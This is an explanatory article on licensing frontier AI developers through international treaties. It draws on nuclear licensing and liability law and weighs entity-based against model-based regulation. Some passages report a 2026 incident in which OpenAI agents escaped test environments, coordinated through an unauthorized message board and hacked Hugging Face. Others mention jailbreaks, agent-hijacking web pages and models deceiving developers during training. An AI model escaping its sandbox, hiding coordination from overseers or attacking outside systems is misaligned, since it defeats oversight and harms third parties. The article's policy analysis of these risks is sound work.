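# Licensing AI Developers Under International Agreements

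## The licensed nuclear operator and its proposed use for AI developers

A developer licence is a legal permission that an organization must hold before it may train the most capable AI models. No international agreement requires one today. The idea comes from nuclear power, where states agreed by treaty in 1994 that nobody may run a power reactor without a licence and that the licence holder is primarily responsible for the reactor's safety. Some scientists and campaigners want governments to treat developers of advanced AI in a similar way, and one of them made this request to the UN Security Council in September 2026.

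A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that handles many kinds of task) that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer is the organization that trains it, by running a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are developers, but a bank that buys access to one of their models is not.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the running time. For example, 30,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 10^26 FLOP. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most use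 a compute threshold as a first filter for risky models, because more compute tends to bring more capability and because inspectors can count chips. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and an executive order of President Biden, since revoked, set one of 10^26. Specialists still disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the later refinement of the model and the computing it uses in service.

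### Licence, registration and certification

A company that must register an activity can proceed once it has notified the authority, which cannot forbid the activity in advance. Biden's order worked this way, requiring developers above a set threshold to report. If the law requires a licence instead, the activity is unlawful until the authority approves it, and the authority can refuse, attach conditions, or later revoke the licence.

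Aviation regulators certify both products and organizations. A regulator issues a type certificate for an aircraft design after tests and analysis, and a separate operator certificate to each airline after reviewing its crews, maintenance and management. An airline that neglects maintenance can lose its operator certificate even if every aircraft in its fleet has an approved design. In AI, a product certificate would cover one finished model, whereas a developer licence would cover the organization, including its security, its staffing, and models that it uses internally and never sells. AI lawyers disagree about whether it is better to regulate the model or the developer.

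### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties generally bind only the states that join them, so an international agreement on developer licences would have to work through national law. Each state would promise the others to pass a statute forbidding unlicensed training, and a national regulator would enforce the ban against companies. For reactors, Article 4 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety contains that promise. It requires each member to take the legislative and administrative steps needed to carry out its obligations.

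This chain can break in several places. If a state stays out, a developer on its territory has no obligations under the treaty. A state may also join but pass no law, or pass a law but leave the regulator understaffed. Other members can complain to that government, but they usually have no power over the company itself. The nuclear convention has no inspectorate and no penalties. Members write reports on their own safety measures and question each other about them at meetings held at most three years apart.

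### A reactor licence from application to closure

Article 7 of the convention requires each member's law to include national safety requirements, a licensing system that bans operating without a licence, inspections, and enforcement measures up to suspending or revoking the licence. Under Article 8, the state must also have a regulator with enough authority, staff and money, and must keep the regulator's work separate from that of any body that promotes nuclear energy. Article 9 gives the licence holder prime responsibility for safety. An operator that hires a contractor to service its pumps remains responsible for their safety, even if the regulator has approved the maintenance plan.

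A licence, as the convention defines it, can cover siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation or decommissioning. Countries divide these stages differently, though the order is much the same. The United States has traditionally issued a construction permit first and an operating licence later, while Britain grants one site licence for the whole life of the plant and requires the operator to seek consent at set points.

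The applicant begins with a site, a design and a safety analysis, which covers what could go wrong (a pipe breaks, the power supply fails, an earthquake hits) and shows how the plant would keep its fuel cool in each case. The applicant must also have the money and qualified people to run the plant safely for decades. If the regulator accepts all this, construction starts under inspection. During commissioning, the operator loads fuel and raises power in steps, checking at each step whether the plant as built behaves as the analysis predicted. The first permission to operate depends on those results. After that, the operator must stay within written limits and report significant incidents promptly. It remains responsible after the plant closes, and the plant leaves the convention's scope only when the fuel has been permanently removed from the core and stored safely, and the regulator has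 agreed to a decommissioning programme.

The applicant has to show that the plant is safe enough, and the regulator does not have to prove at any stage that it is dangerous. This allocation of the burden of proof is probably what advocates of AI licensing most want to copy.

The system has failed badly at least once. Japan belonged to the convention, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) held the licence for Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in March 2011. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. The regulator was then part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement that Article 8 is meant to prevent.

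### Who pays after an accident

Other treaties settle liability, mainly the Paris Convention of 1960, which western European states concluded, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to states worldwide. Both make the operator, meaning the person whom the state designates or recognizes as operator, exclusively liable for nuclear damage to outsiders. Lawyers call this channelling. A victim must show that the incident caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The victim cannot sue anyone else, such as the reactor's designer or the maker of a faulty valve. The operator can recover its losses only from a supplier whose contract with it expressly allows this, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

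In exchange, states may cap the operator's liability, though members of the revised Paris Convention must now set the cap at 700 million euros or more. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security up to that amount. The courts of one country, normally the one where the incident happened, hear all the claims. The drafters chose this design because victims would otherwise have had to work out which of dozens of firms was at fault, every supplier would have needed its own insurance against the same accident, and reactor vendors were unwilling to sell abroad without protection.

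Japan belonged to neither convention in 2011, but its own law also channels liability to the operator, so the Fukushima accident is a fair test of this approach. Residents knew to claim from the operator, TEPCO. Several thousand people still sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, but the Tokyo District Court dismissed the case in 2016. TEPCO was required to have 120 billion yen of financial cover. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than eighty times as much, and TEPCO could pay only because the state advanced the money.

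Channelling liability to the developer would help some victims of AI accidents too. If an AI agent (a model that acts on computer systems by itself) leaked a hospital's records, the hospital could claim from the developer without first establishing whether the developer, the cloud provider or the business using the agent was at fault. But the cloud provider and the business could not be sued, so they would have less reason to take care. A reactor has one operator on one site, whereas a frontier model can run in many data centres for thousands of customers, so it is much less obvious that the developer is always best placed to prevent the harm.

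In November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country, and she said yes, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Even with a nuclear-style treaty in force, the bank might have trouble finding the right court, because it could be unclear whether the incident happened in Barbados or where the servers were.

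### Proposals to license AI developers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told US senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability, but Congress did not create one. A run of incidents revived the subject, above all the one in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that episode and reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

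On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that frontier AI should be "licensed like other critical technologies", and named medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. In the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he also asked for compulsory liability insurance and a requirement that developers satisfy independent experts that training a given system is safe and that deploying it is safe.

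Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, highlights nuclear power, but Bengio's other two examples, medicines and aviation, work differently. Each medicine needs its own approval in addition to the manufacturer's licence, and aviation has its double system. Bengio demands proof for each system, which sounds like certification, but he demands insurance from companies. He does not say in the speech whether the licence would belong to the model or to the firm. He wants both the companies that develop frontier systems and those that host them to prove that their products are not dangerous, so he is not asking for channelling.

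His two gates, before training and before deployment, resemble a construction permit and an operating licence, but AI systems can cause harm at an earlier stage than reactors can. A reactor holds no significant radioactive hazard until fuel is loaded, so a regulator can allow construction and concentrate on that moment. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before release. A licence that began at release would have come too late, and even a gate before training would have had to cover the tests that follow it.

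ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, works out the licences in more detail in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The plan would turn the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded into independent national regulators that issue three licences. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence and would have to run know-your-customer checks. Firms that build applications on a licensed model would need a third licence, granted automatically unless they add significantly to the model's capabilities. A developer that broke certain bans, such as one on AI systems that improve other AI systems, could lose its licences,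 have its systems deleted by the regulator, and face prosecution.

A data centre running at a full 10^17 FLOP per second needs 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. The compute licence would thus apply to many sites that could not train a covered model alone in any reasonable time, presumably because a developer could spread a training run over several of them.

The plan's main gap is that it is national, while the problem is global. A developer refused a licence in one country could apply in a laxer one, or move to one that requires no licence. Scholefield and her co-authors cite such competition between states as a reason for an international agreement, along with the cross-border reach of AI accidents and the global supply chain for chips. They recommend a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would audit developers above a compute threshold and could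 order a pause. This stops short of a licence in the nuclear sense, because the institutes would step in when they found unacceptable risk, whereas a nuclear regulator keeps the plant shut until it is satisfied.

The harder objection is that a reactor applicant can base its safety analysis on well-understood physics, while an AI developer relies on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues report that specialists regard these tests as immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift the result, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that such tests could not yet certify a system as safe. To address this weakness, the researcher Luca Righetti has suggested designing tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts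 can make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, and Akash Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety.

Nuclear law supports Miotti and Wasil's position. But if the applicant carries the burden of proof and nobody knows what evidence would meet it, the regulator is left with two bad options, refusing everyone or officially approving weak evidence. Supporters of a strict regime would see the refusals as a sign that the system was working. Anyone who thinks that frontier models bring large benefits will find that hard to accept. The state of the science of testing matters more to this dispute than treaty law does.

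### What governments have asked for

As of late November 2026, governments are not publicly negotiating any text that would license AI developers. They have asked for several other things.

On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call does not use the word "licence". Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the appeal is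 not binding and creates no agency, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the future institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is popular but slightly misleading, because national regulators, not the agency, license power plants. The agency publishes safety standards, serves as secretariat for the safety convention, and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. An "IAEA for AI" could therefore exist for years without any developer needing a licence.

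On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to draw up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within the next year, with independent oversight. Noroeste lists common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models among its elements, but no licence. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the result a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres spoke of compatible national approaches and did not want a single regulatory model for all countries.

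The Paris Call is a separate declaration signed by both states and companies. Its corporate signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems when things go wrong, though BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce this. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. In a message to the Barbados summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they get market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This requirement would be the closest to a licence in any of these initiatives, although it would control sales and not training.

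The American government opposes international control of AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quoted President Trump telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that international bodies should help countries build domestic capacity, not set up a global regulatory scheme. In February the United States and Paraguay had cast the only votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel, a body that just writes reports. AP (2026) quoted the American delegate as saying that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies.

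A treaty modeled on nuclear licensing would require countries to cede rather little authority, because each would license its own developers. This would address part of Kratsios's objection, but it would still conflict with Trump's view that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation at home. The administration relies there on a voluntary accord with the large companies.

China's position is friendlier in tone but not much more specific. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should work together more closely and improve their regulation, and China already has binding domestic rules on algorithms and training data. The only concrete understanding between the two powers is a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation counts among the main results of the September meetings.

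The next scheduled step at the UN is a December vote on a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for states. A General Assembly committee approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Western states objected mainly to its passages on sharing technology, as CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The draft does not cover military uses. Neither outlet mentions licences in its account of the draft's 13 points, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind members.

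In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. That deadline is a month away and no such agreement is in sight. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so the framework he asked for in Barbados now depends on his successor and on whichever governments choose to start drafting it.

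## Choosing the organization as the thing regulated

Bengio left open whether to license models or companies, but anyone drafting a treaty would have to decide. States could approve each model, give each developer one licence for everything it does (as they do with banks), or require both (as in aviation).

Lawmakers choose both a trigger, the measurable condition that brings a developer under the law, and the developer's duties, which may concern a single model or the whole company. They can base one on the organization and the other on the model. If the trigger is a feature of the organization, such as its yearly spending, lawyers call the rule entity-based.

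### What compute thresholds miss

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case for entity-based rules. Dean Ball wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, shortly before Ball joined the White House as an AI adviser. The paper is about American law, but most of its reasons also apply to a treaty.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

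These reasoning models also made training compute a weaker predictor of capability. They do better on many tasks when given more computing time per question, so their ability depends partly on the compute used to run them (inference compute). The refinement that follows the main training run has also grown, from about 1% of training compute to 10 to 20% by mid-2025, according to observers.

Estimates from the research institute Epoch AI support the point. On Epoch's index of capability, which combines many test scores, xAI's Grok 4 scores 147, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released some months later, scores 148. The margins of error overlap, so the three are roughly equal. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, and Kimi K2.5 about 5.8 × 10^24, though it labels the first two figures speculative.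 If the figures are roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover Grok 4 but not GPT-5, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 would not cover Kimi K2.5.

Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute that generated artificial training data, or the part of a run that it had to repeat after a crash. It is also unclear whether a more efficient successor designed by a covered model would itself be covered. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting discarded branches of development and the "teacher" models whose outputs train smaller ones, because developers could otherwise leave out much of their work. States in a treaty would need to settle these questions the same way, or a model could be covered in one country but not another. They would also be relying on the developers' own figures.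 According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

*Beyond Training* (2026) credits the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos with a list of four ways a developer can deliberately stay under a threshold: refining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of earlier models, enlarging an existing model, and using far more inference than usual.

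Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early to use dangerous capabilities themselves as the trigger for regulation. Specialists disagree, for example, about how to measure a tendency to deceive, which would probably emerge during training, when it is hardest to test for. Such a trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for the tendency, since finding it would subject them to regulation.

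### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. A foreign government might steal a much cheaper training method that the developer guarded badly, or a new employee whom the developer failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. A rule about models would not deal with either case. It could also miss dangers that come from combining models. A company might have a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a good deal about them. Each could pass its own test, and the company could still create a serious risk by letting them work together.

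Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Drug development is slow, and a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next, so regulators can examine drugs one at a time. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its controls can make a sound product risky overnight, so American law sets many of a bank's obligations by features of the bank, such as its size. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more like a bank's services because its safety depends on the developer's daily work, such as blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and catching web pages with hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

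The comparison works for models that developers run on their own servers, but much less well for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can no longer repair or withdraw it. Publishing weights is therefore close to shipping a drug, and there is a good case for examining such a model before release, whatever licence its developer holds.

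The last part of their argument is that frontier companies change more slowly than their models do. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. A regulator that approved models individually would have had six applications from one company in under nine months, not counting the smaller versions, and would have had to decide each time whether the model was really new. That question matters much less when the organization is licensed. The developer could report at fixed intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it trains, stores or runs, and report major decisions in between, whether or not it called the result a new model.

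### Model-by-model approval in practice

The United States drifted into something like model-by-model approval in 2026 without passing a law for it. In May, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed reported White House plans, labelled an "FDA for AI", to vet frontier models before release. An executive order then set up a testing programme that the administration called voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount.

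Ball's essay from the same month, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, called the outcome a de facto licensing regime for models, with requirements nobody knew. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he wanted the government to certify independent auditors, who would check each company against its own published safety plans. His complaint is about approval without criteria. A licence for the whole organization would be just as arbitrary if nobody published the conditions for getting one, and a refusal would stop far more of the company's work.

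Ball is no longer a neutral party. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) identifies him as head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which an entity-based rule would certainly cover. Such a rule would add to OpenAI's duties, but it could also spare the company delays to individual releases. Those delays would be expensive if, as Ball argues, developers earn back the cost of a frontier model in its first few months on the market.

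### Models that never leave the company

Developers use their best models in-house to write code, run experiments and help design the next model, often with fewer safeguards than on the versions customers use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four 2025 measures treat this internal use: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It finds ways for an internal model to escape oversight under each.

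The AI Act exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market. But it also counts a company's own use as putting a system into service, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that does research for its owner. The code of practice covers a model's whole life cycle, but it lets the company define acceptable risk and requires a detailed report only when the company puts the model on the market. The federal bill would prohibit deployment by developers that fail to comply, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition could not apply to a model the developer kept in-house.

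SB 53 and RAISE go further by requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then refines it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable. If the company judged every change to be minor, it would have had nothing to disclose in the meantime, and the quarterly summary would not include the underlying test data.

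Regulators also cannot ask about a system they do not know exists. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York's law helps by requiring large developers to register with a state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the register does not list their internal systems. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

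An entity-based rule closes part of this gap. A developer that passes a spending trigger needs a licence even if it never releases anything, so nobody has to determine when its research became deployment. A regulator could identify such companies largely from their financial accounts. But SB 53 and RAISE already place their heaviest duties on large developers, and the other problems remain. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own scheme has a similar gap, because developers would report decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability but would judge for themselves which decisions qualified.

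To close the rest of the gap, the licence would have to require a current list of internal systems and give inspectors access to those systems and to the test records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a similar scope for outside audits, covering a company's security and internal deployment as well as its products. Such access would also have covered the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

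### When smaller developers catch up

An entity-based rule with a high trigger reaches only the companies that spend the most, which may be too few if others can soon build models with the same abilities. Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

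The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, and a separate entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months on a test using photos of furniture assembly. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

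Even eight months is not long. A licensed developer might discover in January that its new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and block that ability. By the autumn, anyone might be able to download a model of similar general ability from another company, perhaps without the safeguard. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated this, and reply that the leading companies will still run risks of their own, such as models that deceive their developers during training, so the rule stays necessary even when it is no longer sufficient. They admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, though they favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure.

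Compute thresholds have the same problem, probably to a greater degree. Kimi K2.5 appears to have needed less than 10^25 FLOP to train, but a low enough spending threshold could still cover its developer, Moonshot, if China joined the agreement. No threshold would cover people who have already downloaded the weights. The lag is therefore a strong reason to include China in the agreement, and a weaker reason to regulate models rather than organizations.

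### Large firms and their regulators

The common objection that regulation protects large firms, because small ones cannot afford to comply, is fairly weak against the rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. The rule's high threshold puts the costs on the biggest companies and leaves their challengers alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on company size may catch big firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI research would avoid most of this problem.

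The objection is stronger against a licence. A start-up about to cross the licensing threshold would have to wait for the regulator while its licensed rivals carried on. The wait would protect those rivals less if the regulator decided quickly or could issue provisional licences.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a more serious worry. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of 2023 workshops, warned about capture by powerful incumbents. They also thought licences for training were premature, partly because government agencies lacked the expertise. The workshops relied on staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board.

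A licensing agency in the United States would supervise perhaps five to ten companies, meet the same people every year and rely on their knowledge. Japan's nuclear regulation had a similar arrangement before Fukushima, and it failed. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, generously estimates that the United States has about 500 top AI researchers, and he doubts that they would leave the laboratories to audit them.

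Reviewing models one at a time does not remove the danger. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that would examine models up to 30 days before release. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* objected that the industry would fund and help equip the body, even though each company would badly want its rivals' releases held back and its own let through. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, published in June, includes a mandatory government evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the evaluators could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed the deadline.

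Licensing organizations would let anyone who controlled the regulator shut down a company's entire frontier work, whereas control over model approvals would only let them delay or block particular products. A government that wanted to punish a company for political reasons could easily use the licence to do so. Drafters can reduce this risk with published criteria and a right of appeal to a court.

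### A reactor stays where it is

Ball and Ramakrishnan place nuclear regulation at the strict end of what an entity-based regime might require, with continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and operating licences for specific sites. The comparison with AI does not hold for site licences, because a reactor cannot leave the country that licensed it. Inspectors can visit the same building for forty years, and the plant stops running if its operator loses its licence.

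A developer's most valuable assets are its weights, methods and staff, all of which can cross borders. It can also rent computing power or open a subsidiary abroad, so losing its licence in one state might not stop it. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that governments can regulate the use of AI within their borders, but that the global structure of frontier development weakens their usual tools.

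Developers do rely on some heavy equipment, since frontier training takes very large data centres and scarce advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests supplying the newest chips only to participants in the regulatory scheme, so that a company that moved to escape its licence would struggle to train its next model. This would tie the licence to something physical, somewhat like a reactor site, for as long as frontier training depends on scarce chips. Judging by Epoch's compute figure for Kimi K2.5, it would do much less to hold back a developer content to stay a few months behind.

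### A model as the trigger, the company as the subject

Drafters can also combine the two approaches by using a model as the trigger and then regulating the whole company. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, the law would apply to any developer that had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP or at least $100 million of compute. It would cover everything the developer did, including its security and its internal use of smaller models.

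Aster Labs, an invented company, spends 700 million dollars a year on AI research. It has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a dozen small reasoning models with far less compute, and it uses the best of the small models only for its own research. In this example, a rule for models would cover those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a rule for companies would cover those that spend more than 500 million dollars a year.

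| Design | What the law covers at Aster Labs | If Aster Labs had trained only the small models |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based rule | The large model | Nothing |
| Entity-based rule | The whole company | The whole company |
| Hybrid | The whole company | Nothing |

The hybrid solves the problem of internal use only for companies that have trained a large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a sensible step towards a fully entity-based rule. In the hybrid's favour, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it from outside. The report still advises against relying on compute alone, and *Beyond Training* considers a compute threshold useful only as a first screen.

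Any numerical trigger gives people a reason to stay just below it. Toner and Fist recall that when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could split a training run in the same way, or divide its budget among several companies, although courts and regulators already have tests for when to treat such companies as one.

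The hybrid is probably the easiest design to agree on for the first years of a treaty. Existing laws already use compute as a trigger, and foreign inspectors may find it easier to count chips than to audit a company's research budget. Spending becomes the better trigger as developers get more out of small models and keep more of their work in-house. Approving individual models makes most sense when a developer is about to publish the weights. It could also suit narrow models, such as those that predict protein structures, whose makers may spend too little to need a developer licence. A small biology company would then have to submit its model for testing but would not have to open its whole organization to inspection.

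## Deciding who issues the licence

Each state licenses its own power reactors, and no international body does so. An agreement on AI developers could copy this arrangement and have governments review each other's licensing. Alternatively, an international body could certify states, and members could bar products from any state that failed. It could also approve developers directly, as the International Seabed Authority does with companies that want to mine the ocean floor.

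### National licences under outside review

Governments give up very little under national licensing. Their regulators can already inspect companies and take them to court, and a developer's secrets stay with its own government. The weak point is the international review of those regulators. The nuclear convention relies on countries to report on themselves, which did not fix the problems at Japan's regulator before Fukushima.

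In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that each country keep its own rules for frontier training, starting with a duty to notify the government and perhaps ending with official approval before each run. An International AI Agency would write common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of the technology.

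The agency would start with easy checks, such as comparing a developer's published safety policy with what independent auditors found. Later it could use cryptographic methods to check remotely for undeclared training runs without learning what the chips were computing. Eventually its staff might visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. Belfield expects this process to take a long time, since the IAEA didn't have a model agreement on inspections until about thirteen years after it was founded.

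Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to give states a reason to accept the agency. It is modelled on the rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the newest AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Only a few governments would have to cooperate, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help a state for long, since each generation of chips is soon out of date. Belfield sees no reason why the chip-making states would supply a "compute haven", a country that would attract developers by leaving training unregulated.

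The plan depends heavily on the United States, whose president rejects international control of AI. The threat of losing chips is also weaker against China, because American export controls already restrict which chips it can buy. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, though the agreement would offer China a way to regain access to chips. In 2024 he assumed that each company would produce a new frontier generation only every year or two, which would keep the agency's workload small. OpenAI's six releases in under nine months suggest that the agency would be much busier.

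### Certifying states instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the regulation of firms to their own governments. The organization would examine whether a state had put the international standards into law and could enforce them. In one version, the standards would require each state to issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover the development and deployment of any model above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP, and the second would cover the firms that train such models. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to those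 states.

The idea borrows from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from American routes if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of the organization's standards. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and foreign ports may detain or turn away ships from a state that fails. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, puts states with weak controls on a grey or black list. It also judges states on 11 practical outcomes, so a good law that nobody enforces should not be enough to pass.

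In all three cases, companies lose business when their own government is careless. An airline that cannot land in New York has a strong reason to complain to its transport minister, but it loses nothing from a critical question at a peer review meeting. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

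They also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that failed to apply the import ban would lose its own certificate. Governments usually hope that someone else will take on the burden of punishing a violator, but under this rule they could avoid it only by agreeing to change the rules. The authors admit that this strict version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow in turn.

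National regulators would deal with the firms, so international staff would see fewer trade secrets than under Belfield's plan, in which the agency monitors individual companies and data centres. This matters because rival governments might use an inspectorate to learn how the best models work. A small state without its own experts could ask the organization to monitor its firms, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

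The comparison with aviation is weakest at the border, because officials can see an aircraft land, but a German manufacturer may not know which model wrote the software inside a part it bought abroad. To enforce the ban, members would need records for every link in the supply chain, as the Forest Stewardship Council requires for certified wood. The ban would also have to survive a challenge under trade law. Because the certificate covers a whole country, losing it would hurt careful developers along with careless ones. Officials would probably hesitate for a long time before decertifying the United States or China.

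### Contracts with the operator

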